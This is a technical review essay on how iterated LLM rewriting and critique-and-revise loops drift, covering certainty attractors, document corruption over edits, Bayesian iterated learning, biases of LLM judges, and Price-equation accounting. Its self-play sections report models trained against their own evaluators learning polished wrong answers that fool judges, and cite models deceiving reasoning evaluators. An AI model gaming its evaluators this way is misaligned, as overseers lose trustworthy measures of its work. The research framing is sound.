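A steady rise in certainty could mean that rewriting makes every text more certain, or that it moves every text towards some middle level and most of the texts started below it. To tell these apart, an experiment needs starting texts both above and below that level.

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, wrote ten versions of a passage about artificial sweeteners and weight, with the same facts and length but wording that ranged from "speculative" to "biological certainty". Each version went through 100 chains of 100 steps. At every step, Gemini 3.0 Flash received only the latest text and an instruction to share the important parts with the next AI agent. On a 0-to-10 assertiveness scale, the ten versions started between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended near 4.4. The cautious versions gained up to 1.78 points, and the assertive ones lost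 up to 2.60. The gap between the highest and lowest scores shrank from 4.81 points to 0.60.

In this chain, the direction of drift depended on the starting text. Cautious medical notes would become bolder and advertising copy would become milder. This fits much of what Belem and colleagues found, if the level of certainty their models drift towards is higher than that of most of the sentences they tested. But Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite raised the certainty of about 20% of the scientific sentences that were already confident, which a pull towards moderation would not predict. The models and instructions differed, which may explain the disagreement.

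Ghafouri and Ferrara also passed a 195-word news story about a city renovating its libraries through a chain, after marking 26 pieces of information in it. On average, 8.8 survived. The city's name always survived, while hedges and quotations mostly vanished within the first few steps. The story shrank to about 50 words, which left little room for details such as a councilman's warning that costs were "likely to increase". The request to pass on the important parts explains much of this loss, but it does not obviously explain how people received the results. Readers of the relayed texts gave higher ratings for credibility and polish than readers of the originals did, but remembered the facts less well. The chain therefore produced the kind of text that a fluency proxy rewards, even though nobody was scoring it.

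Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, offer a way to measure both the destination and the pull towards it. They took 20 texts written by people and ran each through chains of 50 rewrites, five times for each combination of six models and three instructions. The instructions were to rephrase the text, to take inspiration from it, or to continue it. Programs measured toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length. For each property the researchers then fitted a straight line that predicts the final value from the initial one:

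*y*₅₀ = *I* + *s* · *y*₀

Here *s* is the share of an initial difference that survives 50 rewrites. If *s* is between −1 and 1, further chains of 50 rewrites would bring the property closer and closer to *I*/(1 − *s*). The researchers call this value an attractor and define its strength as 1 − *s*. For example, if a text of 1,000 characters ends at 900 and one of 2,000 ends at 1,100, then *s* is 0.2 and *I* is 700, so the attractor is 875 characters and its strength is 0.8.

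Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor in this sense, but the strengths varied. Toxicity had the strongest attractor and fell to nearly zero within a few rewrites. Looser instructions produced stronger attractors, with "continue" the strongest and "rephrase" the weakest. Under "rephrase", positivity varied between texts about as much as it had at the start. Length had no attractor common to all models, since GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B made texts shorter on average while GPT-4o mini and Mixtral made them longer.

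Rephrasing pulls text only weakly toward an attractor, which matters here because a critique-and-revise loop is closer to rephrasing than to free continuation. The weak pull also makes the estimated attractors for rephrasing less certain. When the slope *s* is close to 1, the formula divides by a number close to zero, so a small error in *s* changes the estimate a lot.

Perez and colleagues also compared two models before and after post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The assistant versions settled on shorter texts that were harder to read. Post-training can therefore change what texts drift toward, which supports the idea that it contributes to revision bias, although none of the four properties measures confidence or accuracy.

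### Damage without a known direction

Repeated rewriting can also damage a text without making it more impressive. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate English documents into another language and back, up to 100 times. They split each result into small factual statements and had another model check how many of them the original document supported.

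With Llama 3.1 8B and news articles, the decline was more than four times as steep through Thai as through French. Among the chains that mixed several languages and models, the steepest decline came from one that used two models and passed through four other languages in each round. After ten rounds, about 5% of its statements still had support. One Thai chain began with a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off the lorry and wrecked a £50,000 car. By the tenth round, a bus had been fined, and by the hundredth, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a rock and an explosion.

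The explosion is more dramatic than the slabs, but one story can't establish an average direction, and Mohamed and colleagues measured only how much of the original remained. Their models were also small, with seven to nine billion parameters. Stronger models may lose less of the original and lose it more slowly.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models, including some of the strongest of early 2026. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers documents from 52 fields, such as accounts, recipes, music notation and computer code. Long editing jobs are hard to grade because there is seldom one correct result. The researchers got round this with pairs of edits that undo each other:

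1. The model receives a document and an instruction, for example to split an organisation's accounts into one file per category of expense.
2. In a new session, it receives the result and the reverse instruction, to merge the files back into one in order of date.
3. A program written for that type of document compares the outcome with the original. For recipes it compares ingredients, steps and tips, so 0.2 kg of butter matches 200 g but 800 g does not.
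4. The outcome becomes the starting document for the next pair.

A perfect editor would return the original after every pair of edits, but so would a model that ignored both instructions, so the researchers checked that the models attempted the edits. After ten pairs, or 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro preserved 80.9% of the content, Claude Opus 4.6 73.1% and GPT-5.4 71.5%, an average loss of about 25%. Across all 19 models, the average loss was 50%. Python code was the exception, and 17 models preserved it almost perfectly. When the researchers extended the test to 100 edits, the decline slowed but did not stop, and GPT-5.4 fell below 60%. Models were improving fast. GPT-4o, the oldest model in the comparison, preserved only 14.7% after 20 edits.

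Laban and colleagues found that about 80% of the total loss came from occasional failures in which a document lost at least ten points in a single pair of edits, although the averages suggest a gradual decline. Between these failures, the models often reproduced the document almost exactly. The weaker models mainly deleted content, while the strongest mainly kept it but introduced errors. This pattern calls for a different remedy from the one in the medical paraphrases, where small biased changes accumulated slowly. A single check that caught these rare failures would prevent most of the damage.

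Neither experiment could have detected directional drift, because both measured only distance from the original, which grows whether errors go in the same direction or different ones. An investigator would also have to check whether the altered accounts tended to look healthier or the altered recipes grander.

Temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters a model's choice of each word, does allow an indirect comparison between these chains and the chains of paraphrases. When Mohamed and colleagues reduced it almost to zero in a chain through French, accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady, while at the highest setting it kept falling. Much of that damage therefore depended on chance. When Belem and colleagues set the temperature to zero, certainty distortion became more common, by 9% to 20% across models, and most of the extra changes were increases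 in certainty. This suggests that the rising certainty is not accumulated noise, which a temperature of zero should have reduced.

### Convergence on a shared prior

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, give a mathematical account of how a chain can acquire a direction without selection. They asked why human languages share so many features. One explanation is selection, in which a useful language helps its speakers leave more descendants, who then speak it. They examined another, called iterated learning, in which each generation learns from the speech of the one before.

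Each learner starts with a prior, *P*(*h*), the probability given to each possible language *h* before hearing anything. After hearing some utterances *d*, the learner updates it by Bayes' rule:

*P*(*h*|*d*) = *P*(*d*|*h*) *P*(*h*) / *P*(*d*)

The resulting probabilities are the posterior. The learner then picks a language at random in proportion to them and produces utterances for the next learner.

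To see where this leads, suppose that the languages of one generation already occur with their prior probabilities. Its utterances then occur with probability *P*(*d*), and the chance that the next learner picks language *h* is

Σ *P*(*h*|*d*) *P*(*d*) = Σ *P*(*d*|*h*) *P*(*h*) = *P*(*h*)

with both sums running over all possible utterances. The last step holds because the probabilities of everything a speaker of *h* might utter add up to 1. The prior therefore reproduces itself from one generation to the next. A chain that starts elsewhere moves towards it, because the first utterances enter the chain once while the prior acts on every learner.

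The paper's simplest example has two one-word languages that differ in which objects the word applies to. Suppose they agree on half the objects, speakers make errors 5% of the time, and every learner has a prior of 60% for the first language. If the chain begins with a speaker of the second language, the formulas give the next three learners a 36%, 50% and 56% chance of speaking the first. That chance settles at 60%, matching the prior, although neither language is more useful than the other.

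In rewriting, the reviser takes the learner's place. The current text is the evidence, and the prior is whatever training has taught the reviser to treat as good prose. If that prior favours smooth, moderately confident text, repeated rewriting will lead there even if the evaluator assigns scores at random. This explanation competes with the view that the loop optimises a score. A loop that maximised a score for confidence should make an assertive draft more assertive, whereas convergence on a prior should tone it down if it began above the reviser's usual level. Both processes can also operate together. Xu and colleagues isolated selection by having models choose among up to 32 translations. A complementary test would run the same reviser on the same drafts without the evaluator, then subtract the resulting drift from the drift in the full loop.

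The theorem makes assumptions that a real loop may break. All the learners must share the same prior and way of learning, which a single model with fixed weights plausibly satisfies. Each learner must see only the previous learner's output, but the prompts in Self-Refine include all the earlier drafts. Many loops also show the reviser the source material in every round, so the text should settle on a compromise between the source and the prior. Finally, the chain must be able to get from any language to any other, or it can become stuck.

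The remaining assumption is that learners choose at random in proportion to the posterior. If they always choose the most probable language instead, a slight preference in the prior can lead to near-uniformity. In the example above, the first language ends up with a share of about 95%, and would do so even if the prior favoured it by only 51% to 49%. The greater distortion that Belem and colleagues saw at zero temperature looks like the same effect, though nobody has tested that link.

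Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, tested the theory on GPT-4. They told it a man's current age and asked how long he would live, then drew a new age at random between 1 and the answer and asked again. After a few rounds, the answers settled into a stable distribution. In a similar chain, GPT-4 saw the results of ten coin tosses and predicted the next hundred, and its prediction determined the coin's bias for the next ten tosses it saw. Most of these chains ended near all heads or all tails, as they do with people. Zhu and Griffiths interpret the distribution that the chains settle into as GPT-4's prior, assuming that a model responds to its prompt roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes.

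Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, showed that the coin result could arise without a prior. A model might simply repeat the proportion it saw, predicting 70 heads in a hundred after seeing seven in ten. The expected number of heads then stays the same, but the actual number changes by chance from round to round until it reaches zero or ten, where it stays. A chain that starts at seven heads has a 70% chance of ending with all heads. Biologists call this random drift, and it can look like a strong preference for extremes. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) reports that chance similarly reduces a simple text generator to a fixed pattern eventually, when the generator is repeatedly rebuilt from a limited sample of its own output.

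Varying the starting point distinguishes random drift from convergence on a prior, because the start affects the odds of each ending only under random drift. When Cui and Yu did this with the coin tosses, GPT-4o mini behaved like the model that repeats its input, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached the same distribution from every start, centred on a fair coin. For life expectancy, the final distribution did not depend on the start for any model they tried.

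The sweetener experiment allows the same test for certainty, since its ten versions began far apart. By the end, the versions that started out assertive averaged 4.54 and those that started out cautious averaged 4.29. The starting point still had a detectable effect, but it was very small, so random drift is an unlikely explanation for the moderate tone they all acquired.

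## Why do model evaluators accept polished errors?

Most critique-and-revise loops give the evaluator no reference answer, so it has to rely on the text and on whatever the model learned in training. That can be enough if the training covered the subject or the model can work the problem out. Otherwise, the evaluator has to judge the text by how it reads, which often doesn't distinguish a polished error from an equally polished correct answer.

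*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes judgement errors from judgement biases. An evaluator makes a judgement error when it misjudges an answer because it lacks the necessary knowledge or reasoning, for example by accepting a claim that the square root of 36 is 7. It shows a judgement bias when something irrelevant to the task, such as tone or layout, shifts its verdicts in a consistent direction. The two probably reinforce each other, since an evaluator that can't tell which answer is right has little except tone and layout to go on.

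The researchers measured bias by having a model rewrite pairs of answers that people had ranked, so that the worse answer gained some feature and the better one lost it. They counted how many of an evaluator's correct verdicts became wrong. GPT-3.5 Turbo reversed 66% of them when the feature was length, 41% when it was attractive formatting and 35% when it was confident wording. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures were 11%, 22% and 6%. Other reasoning models also did much better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, while some small models trained specifically to grade text did worse.

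Not all of these reversals are due to bias. Across the twelve features tested, GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts changed far more often from right to wrong (1,087 times) than from wrong to right (118 times). Claude's changes were more balanced, at 384 and 291, so many of them may reflect inconsistency or side effects of the rewriting.

### Longer no longer means better

The preference for long answers is one of the oldest known biases of model evaluators, but newer models don't share it consistently. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that three of five models preferred padded answers, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter version. All five usually chose the longer answer when its extra length made it complete.

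Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 evaluators and found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, below 0.011 for every model. But they used only one rubric, and a correlation can't show how an evaluator treats padding alone, because ordinary long answers contain both padding and useful detail.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, added padding to answers to test its effect on verdicts. They also sent each original prompt twice to measure how often verdicts change by chance, and subtracted those changes. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers. All five 2026 models tested, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, marked them down, even when the padded answer was better. The effect of an answer's position had also almost disappeared. Swapping the two answers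 changed 37% and 21% of the verdicts of two 2024 models beyond chance, but at most 6% for the newer models. The effects of emotional tone and citations had not weakened.

In a refinement loop with a current evaluator, lengthening an answer may therefore not by itself improve its rating. But the evidence is indirect, because these experiments compared pairs of answers, while many loops score one version at a time.

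### Confident wording with the content held fixed

In 2024, model evaluators generally seemed to be swayed by confident wording. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports that every evaluator it tested, including GPT-4o, marked answers down for expressing uncertainty.

Newer evaluators mostly resist confident wording when they can check the facts. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* with 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. They had a model reword the wrong answers to sound definite and the right ones to sound unsure. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the right answer 99.0% of the time, and two open models did so about 92% and 93% of the time. The paper doesn't report results for the original wording, so some of the mistakes may have had other causes.

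Fake citations did far more harm. When the wrong answers came with invented studies and scholarly jargon, Claude was 78.8% accurate and Gemma 4 26B was 51.0% accurate, which is close to chance. When asked to review its verdicts for this bias, Claude corrected only 28 of 106 mistakes. It usually recognised that the citation was fabricated and the claim false, but still called its verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

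Lukassen and colleagues saw the opposite reaction in 2026 models, which turned away from better answers that carried an invented citation. Some of the invented citations were implausible, which may have made them look suspicious rather than authoritative.

A reviewer of a scientific paper is in a weaker position than either of these evaluators, because it usually can't check the findings. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested such reviewers on 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, half of them accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper in four ways, with language typical of native or non-native English writers, and with confident or cautious phrasing. It was told not to change the content or make grammatical mistakes. Six models then reviewed each version separately and rated it from 1 to 10.

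| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Ratio | Ratio for native over non-native style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 7.0 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 2.9 | 1.1 |

Native-sounding English made no significant difference to any reviewer. The rewrites were different enough to reveal a preference, since GPT-5.5 favoured the native-sounding version 6.8 times as often as the other when told to give weight to linguistic style.

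All six reviewers significantly preferred the confident version. Ties were common and the average difference was small (0.1 to 0.8 points), but a difference that small can still decide a borderline case. With an acceptance threshold of 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21% of the papers only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their cautious version.

Much of the score gap between the confident and cautious versions comes from reviewers penalizing hedging rather than rewarding boldness. The original papers contained 1.5 hedges, such as "may" or "suggests", per 1,000 words. The confident versions had 0.8 and the cautious ones 13.6, so the cautious versions were much further from normal academic prose. All six reviewers scored the cautious versions lower than the originals, but only two, GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3, scored the confident versions significantly higher. In a follow-up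 with three of the reviewers, adding hedges to a confident paper lowered its score with all three. Removing emphatic words such as "clearly" significantly affected only Claude's scores.

The penalty may be partly fair. In one passage, the original said a method was "preserving" a paper's content, while the cautious version said it was "seeking to preserve" it, which a careful reader could take as a weaker claim. An automatic check of factual consistency also scored the cautious versions lower than the confident ones (0.895 against 0.965 out of 1), although part of the gap disappeared when the researchers deleted hedges and emphatic words before checking. No human reviewers rated the rewritten papers, so we don't know whether they would have reacted less than the model evaluators did.

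A model evaluator can agree with people on ordinary papers and still be biased toward confident wording. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the human reviewers on the original papers slightly more than they agreed with each other, yet it showed this bias most strongly.

If a self-refinement loop uses a reviewer's score to decide which revisions to keep, a reviewer that favors confident wording would accept revisions that remove hedges from a very cautious draft, whether or not the evidence had improved. A draft that already read like a typical conference paper would have few hedges to remove.

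### Familiar text and the evaluator's own writing

The reviser tends to move text towards the kind of prose its training made probable. If the evaluator is the same model and likes what it finds probable, the two will pull in the same direction. The usual measure of how predictable a model finds a text is perplexity. For a text of *n* tokens (words or pieces of words) *w*₁ to *wₙ*, it is

Perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σᵢ ln *P*(*wᵢ* | *w*₁, …, *wᵢ*₋₁))

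A model that gives each successive token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4 on that text. Lower values mean more predictable text.

Two 2024 studies shaped the early view of this problem. Panickssery and colleagues found that models better at recognising their own news summaries also preferred them more strongly. Wataoka and colleagues suggested a simpler mechanism, that evaluators favour text with low perplexity, which includes their own writing. Later work has weakened both explanations.

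Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, noticed a flaw in the usual test. Suppose a model answers a question badly and then has to choose between its own answer and a better one. Picking its own looks like favouritism, but the model may simply find the question too hard to judge. The researchers therefore replaced its answer with an equally unsuccessful one by another model and asked again. Only the difference counts as self-preference:

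Δ = *P*(chooses its own worse answer) − *P*(chooses another model's worse answer)

When four earlier studies were repeated this way, the evaluator's uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. In a test of instruction-following, for example, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own worse answers a 38% chance of winning and other models' worse answers about 33%. In the repeat of Panickssery and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured other models' inferior summaries over their own. The evidence for this reversal is weaker than the evidence for the overall reduction, because those tests used only 59 to 173 summaries each and relied on GPT-5 to decide which were inferior. Some self-preference remained elsewhere, especially in the larger Qwen models.

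Authorship labels may bias evaluators more than a text's familiarity does. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that self-preference disappeared in blind evaluation after controlling for text quality and evaluator strictness. Bias returned when labels were added, with models giving their own text an average score of 5.16 under a true label and 4.60 under a false label that attributed it to another model. A refinement prompt that presents the draft as the model's own work could have a similar effect.

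Perplexity still seems to explain part of evaluators' preferences. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reports correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4 between an evaluator's preference and the difference in log perplexity. More predictable answers tended to win, but most of the variation remains unexplained, and the evaluator favoured English over Chinese answers even at equal perplexity. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), self-preference on programming tasks persisted among texts of similarly low perplexity, and was stronger when the evaluator recognised the text as its own. This partly supports the recognition explanation and conflicts with the blind test. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) suggests that response style and post-training data also have an influence.

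An evaluator that can't solve a problem will often accept a wrong answer from any model, so replacing the evaluator in a critique-and-revise loop with a different model of similar ability may help less than expected.

### Training on the evaluator's approval

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Chenyu Zhou makes a more general argument. An evaluator that reads an answer without a reference scores how plausible it looks, and optimising against that score will find the wrong answers that look right. The main experiment used GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems with numerical answers, and the small open model Qwen3-4B. The model trained on its own verdicts, a procedure known as self-play:

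1. The model answers each of 128 training problems four times.
2. The same model scores each answer from 0 to 1 without seeing the reference, and accepts those that score at least 0.5.
3. Training changes the model's weights to make accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely.

Chenyu Zhou then checked the results on 1,319 other problems, using reference answers that the model had never seen in either role. Averaged over three runs, the evaluator's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed near 0.20.

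The gap between the two follows from how the evaluator treats right and wrong answers. Let *a* be the share of answers that are correct. The true-positive rate *t* is the share of correct answers that the evaluator accepts, and the false-positive rate *f* is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

pass rate = *a* · *t* + (1 − *a*) · *f*

gap = pass rate − *a* = (1 − *a*) · *f* − *a* · (1 − *t*)

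The first term of the gap counts wrong answers that passed, and the second subtracts correct answers that failed. Since *f* can't exceed 1 and the second term can't add to the gap, the gap is at most 1 − *a*.

Before training, *a* was 0.209, *t* was about 0.96 and *f* was 0.65, which gives a gap of 0.51, so the evaluator was already badly wrong. Training widened the gap to 0.735, close to the ceiling of 0.79, almost entirely by raising *f*.

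The bound holds for any evaluator because a pass rate can't exceed 1, so it isn't falsifiable, although Chenyu Zhou says it is. The experiments can show how close the gap comes to the bound. The next table gives accuracy before training, which is a fair basis for the bound as long as training doesn't lower accuracy.

| Setting | Accuracy | Ceiling | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
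|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 | 93% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning allowed | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 | 54% |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 | not reported |

Accuracy was so low in the main setting because Chenyu Zhou made the model reply in a fixed format without thinking first, to give it more room for error. Few people would use a model this way for mathematics. With reasoning allowed, the gap was much smaller, partly because there were fewer wrong answers to accept. The evaluator still accepted about half of those that remained, although this figure comes from a single run. On TruthfulQA the gap was slightly negative, so the evaluator wrongly rejected more answers than it wrongly accepted.

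Training changed the answers, not just the evaluator's standards. In a sample of wrong answers, the original, untrained evaluator accepted 65% of those from before training and 89% of those from after. The wrong answers that passed after training were shorter on average and neatly laid out, but contained arithmetic mistakes. In a control experiment that rewarded agreement with the reference answer, the evaluator's pass rate barely changed and accuracy rose by about three percentage points, so the training method itself did not cause the problem.

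Only three of the five Gemma training runs already described showed the effect. It was also weaker with a Llama model that had initially accepted just 13% of its own wrong answers.

### Why other models agree

If Qwen had only learned the quirks of its own evaluator, a different model should have caught the errors. Chenyu Zhou gave the same answers to several other models.

| Evaluator | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
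|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from one run, and the pattern was similar in the other two. Llama's increase was fairly small, but no evaluator became better at rejecting wrong answers. The proposed explanation is that they all respond to how plausible an answer seems. Of 255 wrong answers that gained the panel's unanimous acceptance only after training, 117 had replaced answers that none of the three members had accepted.

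A panel that requires unanimity works best if its members make unrelated mistakes. Let *s* be the plausibility of a wrong answer, and *qᵢ*(*s*) the chance that evaluator *i* accepts it. If every *qᵢ* rises with *s*, and the evaluators are otherwise independent, then

E[*q*₁(*s*) · *q*₂(*s*) · *q*₃(*s*)] ≥ E[*q*₁(*s*)] · E[*q*₂(*s*)] · E[*q*₃(*s*)]

where E is the average over wrong answers. Suppose that half of the wrong answers look convincing and that each evaluator accepts exactly those. Independent mistakes would let one wrong answer in eight past all three, but here the panel accepts half of them.

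In the experiment, the panel accepted 55% of the wrong answers. It would have accepted 47% if its members' mistakes had been independent, so shared taste explains only eight percentage points. The panel failed mainly because each member accepted so many wrong answers by itself. A panel of stricter evaluators might do considerably better.

Using the panel's verdict as the training signal raised the share of wrong answers the panel accepted from 41% to 73%. It also made a larger Qwen model outside the panel easier to fool. Evaluators that reason before scoring have a related weakness. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained against them could earn high scores by deceiving evaluators, including ones not used in training.

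### Committing to an answer first

The evaluator in these experiments, Qwen3-4B, could have done better, since it solved 93% of the problems when it had to work them out itself. Telling it to solve each problem independently and reject any doubtful answer made little difference, and it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers.

Chenyu Zhou then required the evaluator to write down its own final answer before comparing it with the answer under review, and counted the latter as accepted only if the two matched. The evaluator could still see the answer under review while it worked. False acceptance fell to 0.012, or about one accepted wrong answer in a sample of 128 problems. Hiding the answer gave almost the same rate on the full test set, and the evaluator still accepted 97% of the correct answers. A Llama evaluator improved almost as much.

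An evaluator that solves a problem independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 0.07. The evaluator instructed to solve the problem itself had a false-positive rate of 0.719, about ten times as high, so it can't have solved the problem independently. The answer it was shown must have influenced its verdict, an effect called anchoring.

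Anchoring may not fully explain why evaluators accept polished errors. The standard evaluator could write at most 256 tokens, which left little room to work through a problem. In the Gemma experiments, the evaluator that solved problems without seeing the answer had 2,048 tokens and could reason before replying, so some of its advantage there may come from the extra reasoning. The new rule also replaced a score with a simple comparison of two answers, so style could have little influence.

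### From training to revision

Self-play changes a model's weights, but a critique-and-revise loop usually does not. A programming experiment in the same study is the most relevant test of whether the self-play result carries over to such a loop. Qwen3-1.7B, this time with normal reasoning, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, and an evaluator chose among them. Hidden tests showed whether the chosen programs worked.

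With one program per problem, the pass rate exceeded the true success rate by 0.20. With 16 programs to choose from, the gap was 0.588, although the true success rate rose only from 0.27 to 0.29. Much of the increase in the gap comes from having more programs to choose from, as also happened when models chose from up to 32 translations. A larger Qwen evaluator reduced the gap to 0.378. A similar experiment with competition mathematics produced a gap of 0.348.

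The wording of the instructions also had a large effect. On the same programs, a Llama evaluator was too harsh under a strict prompt (a gap of −0.106) and far too generous under a lenient one (a gap of 0.722).

Selection by plausibility can therefore inflate a score without any training. This supports the comparison with loops that keep the best of several revisions. It is weaker evidence about the effect of critique, because nobody told the programmer what was wrong and asked for another attempt. Depending on its quality, a critique might lead the reviser to fix the error or to present it better. A model trained by self-play also carries what it learns from one problem to the next, whereas a loop with fixed weights starts afresh with each text and has only a few rounds to find a convincing mistake.

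In the programming experiment, having the evaluator commit to its own solution before grading helped only when the evaluator was good enough at solving the problems. The gap fell from 0.378 to 0.227 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model but rose from 0.588 to 0.637 for the smallest one, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The method also works only for tasks with a final answer that can be compared with another, such as the number that solves a mathematics problem, so it can't be used to grade an application essay.

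## How do small biased steps add up?

One round of revision does little harm even if the evaluator slightly favors polished text or the reviser occasionally removes an expression of doubt. Over many rounds, the result depends on how these small changes combine with each other and with chance. Biologists and computer scientists have worked out much of the mathematics for populations under selection, and it can be applied to texts with some care.

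### Splitting a change in two

George Price, a chemist and science journalist who took up evolutionary theory in London, found a way to split any change in a population's average into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, explains it in terms of parents and offspring. Let *zᵢ* be the value of some trait in parent *i*, *wᵢ* the number of its offspring (its fitness), and Δ*zᵢ* the difference between its offspring's average value and its own. From parents to offspring, the average trait *z̄* then changes by

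Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w* Δ*z*)/*w̄*

Here E is the average over all parents, and *w̄* is their average fitness. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*) = E(*wz*) − *w̄z̄*, is positive if parents with high values of *z* tend to leave more offspring. Subtracting *z̄* from the offspring's average of *z*, E(*w*(*z* + Δ*z*))/*w̄*, gives the two terms above. Gardner first divides each fitness by the average, so *w̄* is 1 and disappears from the formula.

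In a critique-and-revise loop, the parents can be the revisions that compete in one round, and the offspring those that compete in the next. The covariance term is then the selection effect, and the other term, which Gardner calls transmission, is revision bias.

Suppose four revisions of a paragraph contain 5, 4, 4 and 3 hedges, an average of 4. The evaluator favors confident prose and keeps the one with 3. The reviser rewrites that version four times, and the new revisions average 2.5 hedges. The kept version produced four new revisions (*w* = 4) and the others produced none (*w* = 0), so *w̄* = 1. The selection effect is (4 × 3)/4 − 4 = −1, and the revision bias is 4 × (−0.5)/4 = −0.5. They add up to −1.5, which is the change in the average from 4 hedges to 2.5.

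The equation is an identity that holds for any loop, whatever the evaluator prefers, so it can't predict anything by itself. Gardner quotes critics who compare it to a footballer's remark that the team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that it provides a general definition of selection, which no model of a particular population could do. To forecast the sixth round from the fifth, we also have to assume that the covariance and the revision bias will stay about the same.

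Chance can produce a covariance too. An evaluator that chose at random might happen to keep the version with 3 hedges, and this would appear in the equation as selection. Gardner avoids this by using each parent's expected number of offspring, which makes the selection effect of a random evaluator zero. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, describes change as the sum of selection, bias and a separate noise term that averages zero. In a loop, these correspond to the selection effect, revision bias and random drift.

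### The three loops

In a loop that keeps every revision, all versions have the same fitness, so the covariance is zero. The whole change is then E(Δ*z*), the average change the reviser makes, including any changes it makes in response to the evaluator's feedback.

A loop that keeps the best of several revisions has both terms, as in the example with the hedges.

For a score-gated loop it is simpler to follow each text separately. Let *dᵢ* be the change that the reviser proposes to text *i*, and let *aᵢ* be 1 if the gate accepts the revision and 0 if it rejects it. The same algebra gives the average change per round:

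E(*ad*) = *ā* · E(*d*) + Cov(*a*, *d*)

The acceptance rate, *ā*, scales down the reviser's bias because a rejected revision leaves the text unchanged. The covariance is the drift the gate adds by accepting some changes more often than others. Suppose the reviser removes a hedge from half the texts and adds one to the other half, so that it has no bias and the average number of hedges would stay the same without the gate. If the gate accepts 80% of the removals and 20% of the additions, the texts lose an average of 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 hedges per round.

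How the Price equation divides the change between selection and transmission depends on what counts as a parent. If the parent is a text rather than one of its versions, every text in this example has exactly one descendant per round. The equation then assigns the whole change to transmission, even though the gate caused it. Selection effects from two studies are therefore comparable only if both define the competing units in the same way.

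Subtracting the drift of the reviser alone from the drift in the full loop gives the exact selection effect only if the reviser shifts every draft by the same amount. The transmission term multiplies each change by *w*, so it measures how the reviser alters the versions that survive, not drafts in general. Suppose a reviser moves every text a fifth of the way towards a certainty of 0.5. It raises an ordinary draft at 0.4 by 0.02, but it lowers a draft at 0.7, which an evaluator has chosen for its confidence, by 0.04. The subtraction would then make the selection effect come out 0.06 too small.

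### Selecting on the score, changing the accuracy

When breeders select animals for one trait, other traits often change too. Biologists call this a correlated response. It is one proposed reason why programs evolved by computer grow longer even though nobody rewards length. The size of the response follows from the Price equation.

Let *s* be the proxy score of a revision and *q* its accuracy. Fit a straight line that predicts accuracy from the score:

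*q* = *q̄* + β(*s* − *s̄*) + *e*, where β = Cov(*q*, *s*)/Var(*s*)

The slope β is the regression of accuracy on the proxy, Var(*s*) is the variance of the scores, and *e* is the part of accuracy that the line misses. Putting this into the covariance term gives the selection effect on accuracy:

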